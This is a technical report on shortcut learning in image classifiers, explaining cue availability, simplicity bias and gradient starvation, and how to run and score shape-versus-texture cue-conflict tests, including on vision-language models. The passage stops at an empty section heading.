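# Reducing Shortcut Learning in Vision Models: Training Methods, Architectures and Tests

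## What shortcut learning is and why training produces it

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained model to solve its task with a rule that works on the training data, and on test data of the same kind, but fails elsewhere. It occurs across machine learning, but the best-studied cases come from image classification, where a neural network assigns a label to an image. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gathered many such failures and argued that they were symptoms of one problem. In one case, a classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its prediction on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

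Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a model trained to tell the two apart can use either the animal or the ground under it. A *cue* is any property of an image that carries information about the label. The most common cues are shape, colour, background and *texture* (a local surface pattern, such as fur, that repeats with roughly the same statistics across a region). The *intended feature* is the cue that the designer wants the model to rely on because it should stay valid wherever the model will run. In this example, it is the animal's shape. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions that matter. Grass is a shortcut for "cow" if the model will also need to recognise cows on beaches.

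So the same cue can be a shortcut for one purpose and acceptable for another. A model that only sorts pictures from the website that supplied its training images may see very few cows on beaches, so it can use grass to recognize cows and still do well. Relying on grass becomes a problem when there is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the data the model is tested or used on. Images from the same source as the training data are *in-distribution*, and images from a different source are *out-of-distribution*. Much of the literature uses "spurious" where this report uses "shortcut", and the words are interchangeable for most purposes.

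### Why held-out accuracy cannot settle the matter

Developers usually split one collection of images at random, train on one part and report accuracy on the other. This can expose a model that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that relies on grass to recognise cows, because grass appears with cows just as often in the held-out part.

Suppose that every cow in an image collection stands on grass and every camel on sand. The rules "grass means cow" and "cow-shaped means cow" then give the same answer on every image, so held-out images from the same collection cannot distinguish them. Real collections have exceptions, but rare ones have little effect on accuracy. Two rules that agree on 98% of images can differ in accuracy by at most two percentage points, which is easy to mistake for a difference in tuning.

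Geirhos and colleagues built a toy version with drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three pass an ordinary held-out test. A plain three-layer network learned the position rule, and its accuracy fell to chance on test images where position was unrelated to class.

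When several rules fit the training labels, something else must determine which one the model learns. This can be further data in which the cues disagree, such as images of cows on sand. Without such data, it will be an assumption that the designer has built in, knowingly or not. *Inductive bias* is the name for whatever leads a model to one solution among those that fit the training data. Its sources include the architecture, the treatment of the training images, the objective and the optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts the weights. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so it would have had no easy access to the position rule for stars and moons. Collecting more images from the same source does not remove the ambiguity, and Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large data sets usually contain many shortcut opportunities.

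For anyone judging a claim about a model, they adapt an old rule from animal psychology: do not credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would explain the result equally well. The burden then falls on out-of-distribution tests. A useful one, on their account, involves a clear shift, has a well-defined right answer, and is hard for current models. (Photographs of cows on beaches qualify on the first two counts. White noise does not, because nobody can say what the right label would be.)

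### Predictive cues and available cues

Training often settles on a cue that is not the best predictor of the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this by separating two properties of a cue. *Predictivity* is how reliably the cue indicates the training label. If the ground matches the animal in 90% of the images, its predictivity is 0.9. *Availability* is how easily the network can extract the cue from the pixels. The ground is more available than a cow's outline because it fills much of the picture and is mostly one colour, while the outline changes with every pose and viewpoint.

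Their synthetic data let them set how predictive a cue is and how available it is independently. Each example begins with two hidden numbers, one for a core cue and one for a shortcut. Each number's average differs between the two classes, and the further apart the averages, the more predictive the cue. They then embed both numbers in a 100-dimensional input. Multiplying a number by a larger factor makes its cue more available, much as if it took up more of an image. Passing the number through random nonlinear layers makes the cue less available, because the network has to undo those layers.

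Using a shortcut can be correct. If the ground adds information, the best possible classifier for that data will use it too. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure *shortcut bias*, the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of a statistically optimal classifier. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is zero when the network relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the optimal classifier does.

When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive, and one network plotted in the paper had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones on the same data. Linear models were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias.

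The paper also gives a theoretical account for very wide two-layer networks. Write *a* for the amplification of a cue and *μ* for the distance of its class averages from the decision boundary, so that a larger *μ* means a more predictive cue. In a linear network the sensitivity to the two cues is equal whatever their amplifications. In a network of ReLU units (which pass positive values and turn negative ones into zero), the difference in sensitivity has the sign of

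a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂².

The network therefore favours the cue with the larger product of amplification and class separation. A cue that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of about 1.04, and one that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of about 1.28, so by this formula the weaker cue needs only about 1.24 times the amplification to match the stronger one. This figure is rough because the derivation approximates the ReLU network by a simpler function and assumes little spread within each class, and the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the quantity under study. The derivation gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size in a deployed network.

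The pattern held in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues, and trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on them. The network favoured the larger object, and at a size ratio of four it did so even when that object was less predictive. They also tested photographs from Waterbirds, a data set of birds against land or water backgrounds. The bird matched the label 99% of the time, yet as the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on mismatched images fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of that accuracy. This is probably the paper's most useful result for practitioners, because it suggests that they can weaken a shortcut without knowing how to remove it.

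A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the label are harder to separate outside synthetic data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability in trained networks and finds that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label. The measure also missed a shortcut that the network learned late when another one was present.

### Competition between simple and complex cues

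A cue can also be easy because the rule that uses it is simple. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that cue alone. One piece is enough if a single threshold separates cows from camels, but the boundary needs several if cows and camels alternate in bands.

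Their best-known experiment places a handwritten digit from MNIST and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 in one image, one above the other. One class always pairs a zero with a car, and the other always pairs a one with a truck. The training set has 50,000 of these pairs. Both halves are good evidence of the class, and a network given only the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy.

Shah and colleagues trained four kinds of convolutional network on the joined images, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. To find out which half the networks relied on, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of another image picked at random. Swapping the digits scrambled the outputs, but swapping the photographs had essentially no effect on them or on the networks' confidence, so a zero joined to a truck was still classified as a car.

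These networks were capable of learning the harder cue. In purely numerical versions of the task, networks of the same kind learned the complex cues to 100% accuracy once the experimenters deleted the simple one. When the simple cue was present, the network used only that cue, even with 249 complex cues available.

In a further experiment, the shortcut also hurt accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple cue so that it could support at most 95% accuracy, while several complex cues each allowed 100%. Fully connected networks of six sizes scored between 94% and 95% on the test data. When they randomised the simple cue, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. The networks still relied on the simple cue after a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay. Combining several networks in an ensemble did not get the networks to use the complex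 cues, and neither did adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause errors).

These data sets are deliberately extreme. Few real photographs contain anything as clean as a digit on a blank background, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the effect extends to natural data. On the designed data sets, the effect has been fairly persistent. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) used a ten-class version and found that out-of-distribution accuracy did not recover later in training. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the two-class task and reports that treating the leading components of the weights' evolution as the most important features led to networks that do use the photographs. If that result holds up, networks ignore the photographs because of how they are usually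 trained, not because they are unable to use them.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated 100,000 images, each with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They selected training sets in which two of the three properties predicted the label perfectly. After training, they froze the network and fitted a simple linear classifier to its internal activations to measure how well each property could still be identified from them.

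When two properties were both useful for predicting the label, the networks never represented them equally. AlexNet and ResNet-50, two convolutional networks of different generations, both represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture. Networks with random weights already showed the same order, with colour the easiest property to read, then shape, then texture. Training sometimes made the less strongly represented property harder to read than it had been at the start, although that property predicted the label perfectly. Separate experiments on binary strings compared a cue that a single linear layer can extract with one that needs a nonlinear combination of inputs. In some cases, the easier cue suppressed the harder one even though the harder one was more predictive.

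Networks trained on ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, tend to classify by texture before shape, so the order colour, shape, texture does not hold for all vision networks. Hermann and Lampinen drew their own shapes and textures, and they measured which cues a network represents, not which it uses to classify. Their more general finding is that how easily a cue can be read from a network before training partly predicts which cue the network will represent afterwards.

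### Gradient starvation

A network unsurprisingly learns the easy cue first, but it is harder to explain why it doesn't then learn the other cues, which are still in the data.

The answer lies partly in the loss function. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy. For two classes with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and a network output *f* whose sign gives the prediction, the loss on one example is

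log(1 + exp(−y·f)).

Training uses the gradient of this loss to move the weights in the direction that reduces it fastest. Each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(y·f)). This factor is one half when the network is undecided about the example and close to zero when the network classifies it correctly and confidently. The same factor applies to every weight, so once the network has used grass to classify a photograph of a cow confidently, it learns almost nothing more from that photograph about either grass or cows.

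Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues analysed this effect in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) and argued that it is a leading cause of lopsided feature learning. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had coined the term "gradient starvation" for a related case, in which the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of the rarest.

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. They then shifted the points very slightly, so that a straight line just fit between the classes, and the network used only the horizontal axis. Its loss was close to zero and its confidence was high, although the boundary passed very close to the data points. Neither longer training nor weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation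 or a different optimiser restored the curved boundary.

They also prove a version of the claim for very wide networks whose behaviour stays close to linear in their weights, on a two-class task with two slightly coupled features. Under these conditions, strengthening the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. This holds at the end of training, so the stronger feature does more than delay the learning of the weaker one.

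The analysis points to a remedy called *spectral decoupling*, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This discourages overly high-confidence predictions, so the examples keep contributing to training. In the two-dimensional demonstration, it restored the curved boundary.

Starvation can help when the dominant cue stays reliable in use, because ignoring the weaker cues keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in the training set. Geirhos and colleagues point out a similar effect in animals. An animal that has learned that a flash of light means food sometimes fails to learn that a new, equally reliable signal also means food.

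### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Cows are labeled +1 and camels −1, and the model receives two inputs. The outline input, which is the core feature, is +1 for a cow-like outline and −1 for a camel-like one, and its sign matches the label's in 95% of images. The ground input, which is the shortcut, is +5 for grass and −5 for sand, and its sign matches the label's in 90% of images. Its larger size represents the shortcut's greater availability. The model is a logistic regression, the simplest classifier that trains on cross-entropy. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and classifies the animal as a cow if the sum is positive.

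Both weights start at zero, so every image starts with a factor of one half. The size of the gradient for each weight is then

- outline: ½ × 1 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45
- ground: ½ × 5 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 2.0

One step of unit size sets the weights to 0.45 and 2.0. The model classifies an image by multiplying these weights by the inputs, so the size of the ground input counts a second time. The outline contributes 0.45 to the output and the ground contributes 10.

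For an image of a cow on sand, the outline adds 0.45 to this model's output and the ground subtracts 10. The total is −9.55, which gives a probability of about 0.007% that the animal is a cow. Because 10 always outweighs 0.45, the ground always determines the prediction. The model scores 90% on held-out images from the same source, but 10% if the association reverses so that 90% of the animals stand on the wrong ground. A rule that used only the outline would score 95% in both cases.

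Starvation has also begun. Assume that the outline and the ground err independently of each other. After the first step the training images divide as follows:

| Which cue agrees with the label | Share of images | Output × label | Factor in the next gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 85.5% | 10.45 | 0.00003 |
| Ground only | 4.5% | 9.55 | 0.00007 |
| Outline only | 9.5% | −9.55 | 0.99993 |
| Neither | 0.5% | −10.45 | 0.99997 |

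Nine-tenths of the images now contribute almost nothing to training. The gradient for the outline falls from 0.45 to 0.09, and nearly all of what remains comes from the images where the ground is misleading. If the ground had agreed with the label in every image, the gradient for the outline would be about 0.000002. This is roughly the situation with the digits and the photographs.

If training continues in this example, the misleading images push the ground weight down while the outline weight keeps growing. At convergence, the outline contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, and the ground contributes ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.20, so the model follows the outline whenever the two disagree. This fits the finding of Hermann and colleagues that linear models are nearly unbiased. The arithmetic above therefore explains why a shortcut leads early in training, but not why it persists.

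The logistic model has two weights, so it can only reduce its loss on the misleading images by relying more on the outline. A large deep network can instead memorise those images individually or use some incidental detail in each. Its loss and gradient then go to zero, and it may never learn to rely on the outline as much as on the shortcut.

### Cue reliability over the course of training

In everything so far, a cue's reliability stayed fixed throughout training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They gave each class its own artificial texture and controlled the probability *p* that an image carried the texture of its true class. Their main test used conflict images, in which the object belongs to one class and the texture to another.

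The largest part of the study overlays these textures on CIFAR-10 photographs. In one set of runs, Park and colleagues took fixed features, mostly from pretrained networks, and trained only a simple classifier on top. With *p* at 0.10, which is chance for ten classes, the classifier identified the correct object in 56.9% of conflict images. Accuracy fell to 44.9% at 0.75 and to 11.4% with a perfectly predictive texture, when the classifier predicted the texture's class 85.5% of the time. Degrading the images while leaving the texture perfectly predictive lowered accuracy further, to 5.6%. Blurring the training images therefore probably won't discourage shortcuts, because the correlation itself has to be removed.

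These runs show that reliability matters, but they have only one stage of training, so they cannot show that *early* reliability matters. Experiments with two stages of training can test this, and their results are mixed. With handwritten digits, a small convolutional network trained at one level of reliability, then spent one epoch (one pass through the data) on images rich in the shortcut. After that epoch, it still classified 63.3% of conflict images correctly if it had started at *p* = 0.25, but only 12.5% if it had started at *p* = 0.75. With CIFAR-10 photographs, the early advantage mostly disappeared. Networks trained from scratch at *p* = 0.10 scored 30.5% on conflict images, then fell to 4.7% after a single shortcut-rich epoch. By epoch 48, they and all the other networks had fallen to zero.

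Park and colleagues conclude that breaking the correlation once does not protect a model permanently, and the photograph results support this. A team that trains carefully and then fine-tunes on a convenient data set full of cows on grass should expect to lose most of the benefit. However, the textures were artificial overlays, and a texture that perfectly predicts the label is a harsher test than most real backgrounds would be.

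Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, looked at the optimiser instead. Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common. In their model, each training image is a player, and its strategy is to push the weights towards either a part of the network that detects the core cue or a part that detects the shortcut. The payoff is the drop in that image's loss. They prove that the population ends up with the shortcut strategy when every update uses the whole training set. It ends up with the core strategy when each update uses a small random batch.

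The proofs rely on strong assumptions, especially that separate core and shortcut subnetworks already exist early in training. The experiments use a two-class version of MNIST in which colour matches the label 90% of the time. Colour accounted for 25.4% of the variance in the raw images and digit class for 16.6%. The network learned colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later, much as in the logistic example. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut. The images' gradients still separated by colour after training with the full dataset in each update, but separated by digit after training in batches of 128.

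Li and colleagues also cite test accuracy, which was 98.06% with small batches and 97.10% without. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so colour was just as helpful. A network using only colour would have scored about 90%, so both networks were evidently reading the digits much of the time. Small batches also can't be a general cure, because Shah and colleagues varied batch size among other settings and their networks still ignored the more predictive cues.

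## Running a cue-conflict test of shape against texture

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate "cat", so a correct answer does not show which one a network used. Shah and colleagues could test which half of their joined images a network relied on by replacing one half, but a cat's outline and fur cannot be separated this way because they occupy the same pixels. The usual solution is a *cue-conflict image*, which combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

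Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, built the standard set of cue-conflict images and tested both networks and people on it. They had first tried reducing objects to black silhouettes or edges, and the networks recognised far fewer of these than people did. However, networks tend to fail on any picture that looks unlike their training data, so the missing texture was not necessarily the cause. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs and contain evidence for both answers.

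### Building the images

The set has 16 categories: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 colour photographs for the shapes, ten per category, each with a single object on a white background. They collected 48 images for the textures, three per category. An animal's texture image is typically a patch of skin or fur that fills the frame. Bottles have no distinctive surface of that kind, so a "bottle texture" is a photograph of many bottles side by side.

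They ran all these source images through four networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and replaced any image that at least one network got wrong. Otherwise, a network might ignore a patch of elephant skin in the test only because it could not recognise it. Anyone testing a different model should repeat this check, because they only checked the images against those four.

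The next step is *style transfer*, which merges one shape image with one texture image. Geirhos and colleagues used the method that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge published in 2016, which relies on a convolutional network that can already recognise objects. Each layer has many filters, and each filter produces a map of how strongly it responds at every position in the image.

*Content* is the maps themselves, so it includes where things are: an ear at the top left, a paw at the bottom. *Style* is a table of how strongly each pair of filters responds together, added up over the whole image. If *F*ᵢₖ is the response of filter *i* at position *k*, the entry for filters *i* and *j* is

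Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ.

Adding over positions discards the layout, so the table can record that fine dark lines occur on grey wrinkles, but not where on the animal. The method then adjusts the pixels of a new image in small steps until its content is close to the cat photograph's and its style is close to the elephant skin's.

Style is a reasonable stand-in for texture because neither has a fixed layout. Geirhos and colleagues define shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that some shape information leaks into the style.

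The source images allow 160 × 48 = 7,680 combinations, too many for one person to view in a session. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280, five for each pairing of a shape category and a texture category. They excluded from their analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle filled with bicycle texture. This left 1,200 images, or 75 per shape category.

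### Collecting the answers

A network trained on ImageNet gives a probability for each of 1,000 classes, many of them narrow. To compare networks with people, Geirhos and colleagues mapped these classes to the 16 categories using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. "Tabby cat", for example, becomes "cat". In their opening illustration, a ResNet-50 gave a plain photograph of a cat a 71.1% probability of being a tabby. When the same cat had the texture of elephant skin, the network answered by texture, and its top three classes were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan.

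Human participants take the test as a rapid series of trials. In each trial, a fixation square appears for 300 milliseconds, followed by the image and then a mask of visual noise for 200 milliseconds. The mask limits feedback processing in the visual system, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single forward pass. The participant then has 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons.

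The main text of the paper gives the image's display time as 300 milliseconds, but the appendix gives 200. The shorter time is probably right because it fits the totals of 2.2 seconds per trial and 47 minutes for 1,280 trials. Laboratories replicating the human result should state which time they used.

Participants received neutral instructions to click the object category they saw and guess if unsure, and were told that there was no right or wrong answer. They had practised with feedback on 320 ordinary photographs, in which shape and texture agreed, so the practice should not have taught them to prefer either cue. Ten people took this version. The paper's total of 97 participants covers nine experiments, although some later work gives 97 as the sample for this one.

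*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) points out that the icons depicted the categories by shape, which could have nudged people towards shape despite the neutral wording. Geirhos and colleagues ran a control in which ten other people were told to ignore the shape and click the texture's category, but they still mostly chose the shape's. This suggests that the preference is strong, but the control cannot rule out an effect of the icons because it used the same response screen.

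### Calculating the score

Each answer on a conflict image matches the shape, the texture or neither. The *shape-bias score* leaves out the answers that match neither:

shape-bias score = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

An illustrative model gives 300 shape answers, 600 texture answers and 300 other answers on the 1,200 images. Its score is 300/900, or 33%. It recognised one of the two cues on 900 of the 1,200 images, or 75%, which is often called its *cue accuracy*. The score is hard to interpret without cue accuracy, because a model with 100 shape answers, 200 texture answers and 900 others would also score 33%, but with a cue accuracy of only 25%.

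A model that guesses at random among the 16 categories has an expected score of 50%, because it is equally likely to choose the shape's category or the texture's. Its cue accuracy would be only 12.5%. So a score near 50% can mean that a model balances the two cues or that it recognises neither. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) includes an extreme case, a purely generative model with an untrained classification layer, whose results were erratic from one category to the next.

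Sampling error also matters when two models have similar results. If the 900 answers in the illustration were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about three percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because the images reuse the same 160 shapes and 48 textures. In a single category, the same model would give only about 56 answers that match a cue, so the margin is about 12 points. A two-point difference between models is therefore weak evidence, as is a ten-point difference in the "knife" category.

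### The first results

Geirhos and colleagues found a large gap between people and all four networks:

| Observer | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages cover only the answers that matched a cue. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks. In a later run of the test, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2025) reported a cue accuracy of 67.3% for a ResNet-50 with a score of 22.3%. The network therefore named the shape on about 15% of the images, the texture on about 52%, and something else on the remaining third.

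Geirhos and colleagues also found a texture preference in a deeper network, a wider one and a much more compact one. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection, showed the same preference, so ImageNet alone was not responsible. When they made conflict images by filling a silhouette with a texture instead of using style transfer, people still favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker. They consider those images harder to interpret because the two cues are less clearly separate. Still, the result suggests that a score from one way of making the images may not carry over to another.

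Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, adapted the test for children aged four and up. They showed each image for 300 milliseconds, let the children answer by pointing to an icon on a printed sheet, and set no time limit for answering. The children relied heavily on shape, as adults do. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, used these data as a baseline for their networks and reported an average shape bias of 88% among 21 children aged four to six. A strong shape preference therefore appears early, but the children's test differs from the adult one in enough ways that small differences between the ages mean little.

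Macaques seem less consistent. *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision* (Zaidi and Kar, 2024) describes two macaques trained to choose between pairs of object categories. Their accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.89 when shape and texture agreed, but fell to 0.14 for elephant shapes with chair textures, well below the 0.50 expected from guessing. Because this is a conference abstract on two monkeys, it is better evidence that the human pattern is not universal among primates than it is of the strength of the macaques' preference.

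### Choices that change the score

In same-class images, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture, the correct answer matches both cues. A script that checks for the shape first will count it as a shape answer. If the illustrative model got all 80 of these images right, this would raise its score from 33% to 39%. Counting them as texture answers would instead lower the score to 31%.

**The set of permitted labels.** Restricting a network to a few labels forces it to choose one of them even when its top prediction is something else. Kim and colleagues tested convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with and without this restriction. With all labels permitted, average accuracy was 4% for shape and 21% for texture. With only the preselected labels, it was 20% and 30%. Using these averages in the formula gives shape-bias scores of 16% and 40%, so the choice of labels can affect the score as much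 as a change of architecture.

ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog but far fewer kinds of most other objects. Geirhos and colleagues' description of their mapping from these narrow classes to broader categories doesn't specify how to combine the probabilities. Suppose a model shown a dog with elephant skin assigns 0.4% to each of 110 dog breeds, and 10% and 8% to two kinds of elephant. Adding the probabilities gives 44% for dog and 18% for elephant, so the answer counts as shape. Averaging them gives 0.4% and 9%, so the answer counts as texture. Taking the single most probable class also gives texture. Adding favours categories with many classes, and averaging can penalise a category when the probability is concentrated in one of its many classes.

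**Averaging over categories.** Scores vary widely between object categories, as *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* found again in 2026. A paper can calculate one ratio over all the images, or one for each category and then take the mean or the median. Lu and colleagues use the median unless they state otherwise. If a model scored 20% in ten categories and 80% in the other six, its mean would be 42.5% and its median 20%, so a ranking should not mix medians from some papers with means from others.

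Two networks with the same architecture and training data can score differently because they started from different random weights. Lu and colleagues report results from a single training run, or seed, for most of their models. They give a score of 0.34 for their baseline ResNet-50 in one comparison, and an average of about 0.43 in an analysis that follows three seeds through training. These figures are not directly comparable, but they are a good reason to be cautious about small differences between single runs. Gavrikov and colleagues found closer agreement between two publicly available versions of an ImageNet ResNet-50, which scored 22.3% and 23.1%, but comparing two published checkpoints is a poor substitute for repeated training under one recipe.

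### Testing vision-language models

A *vision-language model* takes an image and a written prompt and replies in text, so the experimenter has to decide what to ask and how to turn the reply into one of the 16 categories. Gavrikov and colleagues did this in two ways for a broad set of models, including GPT-4V, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and several versions of the open model LLaVA.

In the multiple-choice version, the researchers asked the models which option best described the image, listed the 16 categories with letters from A to P, and requested only a letter. Models often didn't reply with just a letter, so the researchers also accepted a label, or an explanation from which they could recover the choice. If the letter and the label disagreed, they used the letter. If they could not interpret a reply, they counted it as wrong. Four of the 23 models did not follow the instructions well enough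 for this version.

In the captioning version, the prompt asked for a short description. A separate text model converted the description and the 16 labels into lists of numbers, and the label nearest the description became the answer. This method assigns a category even when the caption mentions none. Another language model estimated that between 11.4% and 60.4% of captions were generic in this way, depending on the model tested, with GPT-4V the highest. Removing GPT-4V's generic captions raised its score from 53.6% to 62.9% and its cue accuracy from 52.7% to 93.1%.

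Most of the models chose shape more often than texture, although none came close to the human score. For models that completed both versions, the average shape score was 61.6% with multiple choice and 63.9% with captions. LLaVA-NeXT 34B shifted more, from 56.0% to 66.2%.

GPT-4V also declined to answer 131 of 1,280 multiple-choice questions. Gavrikov and colleagues state that refusals do not affect the score. The formula does leave them out, but they could still bias the score if, for example, the model refused more often on images it would otherwise have classified by texture.

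Minor changes to the wording of the prompt had little effect on the score. On LLaVA-NeXT 7B, five neutral multiple-choice prompts gave scores between 59.2% and 60.2%. Scores from three captioning prompts varied more, from 63.6% to 67.3%. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model samples words, had no clear effect.

A prompt that names a cue can move the score much further. The researchers first replaced the neutral question with an instruction to identify the "primary shape" or the "primary texture" in the image. Asking for texture usually changed the score more, because the answers to the neutral question were already close to those for shape. They then had a language model write new prompts, giving it the score and cue accuracy after each attempt. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, these prompts produced scores from 49% to 72%, without much loss of cue accuracy. The neutral prompt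 had produced a score of 68.3%, so most of this range is toward texture.

Because the search used the test images, these extremes show what prompting can do and are not fair scores for ranking the model. Gavrikov and colleagues report that instructing people to use texture lowered the human score from 96% to about 70%. Neither people nor the model switched completely to texture when asked.

The neutral score may also be a poor measure of what information the model has. In three models whose output probabilities the researchers could inspect, nearly all the probability went to a single option. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable options were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. Yet other prompts could produce more texture answers, so at least some texture information was available to the language part of the model. A low texture count under one prompt therefore does not prove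 that the model cannot recognise the texture.

Prompts matter even for models that do not write replies. CLIP, for example, is trained to match images with captions and classifies an image by finding the closest label text. For one large version, the score stayed between 60.2% and 61.0% whether the label was a bare word, a short phrase or a combination of 80 phrases. A larger model of the same type, EVA02-CLIP-E/14+, ranged from 62.5% to 65.6%.

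Gavrikov and colleagues also altered the images, and repeating their changes is a useful way to check a test pipeline. When they cut each image into patches of 28 × 28 pixels and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape, LLaVA-NeXT 7B's score fell to 8.4%. Strong random noise, which obscures the texture, raised it to 89.5%. If the score barely moves under these changes, the code that extracts the answers is probably the first thing to suspect.

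The models in this study date from 2023 and early 2024. More recent papers can seem to report newer measurements. For example, Lu and colleagues plot multimodal models beside their own networks, but they took the multimodal models' cue-conflict scores from Gavrikov and colleagues. Anyone who needs a figure for a current model should run the test on it.

### What a report of the score must state

- the image set, how its makers produced it, and whether the model under test recognises the source images
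- the number of shape answers, texture answers and other answers, with refusals and unreadable replies listed separately
- what happened to the 80 same-class images
- whether the model could choose from 16 categories or from all its labels, and the rule for pooling narrow classes
- whether the score is one ratio over all images, a mean over categories or a median, together with the score for each category
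- the exact model version or checkpoint, the number of training seeds and the spread between them
- for a vision-language model, the date of the test, the full prompt, the sampling settings and the rule for extracting answers
- for human participants, their number and ages, the exposure time, the mask, the instruction and the response screen
- whether anyone used the test images to choose the prompt, the checkpoint or the training settings

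## Checking the shape-bias score against other measures

A laboratory can report every item on that list and still misread its result, because the shape-bias score measures only how often a network follows shape rather than texture when the two conflict. A high score alone does not show that the network recognises shapes well, or that it depends on shape when it classifies ordinary photographs, though people often take it as evidence of one or the other.

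### Recognition behind the ratio

Two networks with very different cue accuracy can have the same score. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one network names the shape in 8% of conflict images and the texture in 2%, while another names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both score 80%. The researchers add that a rising score may only mean that a network has become worse at recognising textures.

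Reporting cue accuracy beside the score is one remedy. Doshi, Fel and colleagues, in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, build recognition into the score instead:

corrected score = √( shape answers / (shape + texture answers) × shape answers / all images ).

This gives about 25% for the first network and 80% for the second, but it still combines two quantities into one number. A network that classifies half the images by shape and the other half by texture scores 50%, and so does one that classifies a quarter of them by shape and none by texture.

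Kim and colleagues keep the two cues apart. They show the network an image that contains only one cue, then sort all of the network's labels from most to least probable. If *r*ᵢ is the position of the correct label for image *i*, out of *N* images, then

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ.

An image adds 1 to the sum if the correct label comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/100 if it comes hundredth. Three images with these results give a sensitivity of 0.50. Plain accuracy would be 33%, because both lower ranks count equally as errors. Shape images give the *shape sensitivity* and texture images the *texture sensitivity*. If a single preference figure is still needed, it can be calculated by dividing the shape sensitivity by the sum of the two sensitivities.

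### Cues that leak and compete unequally

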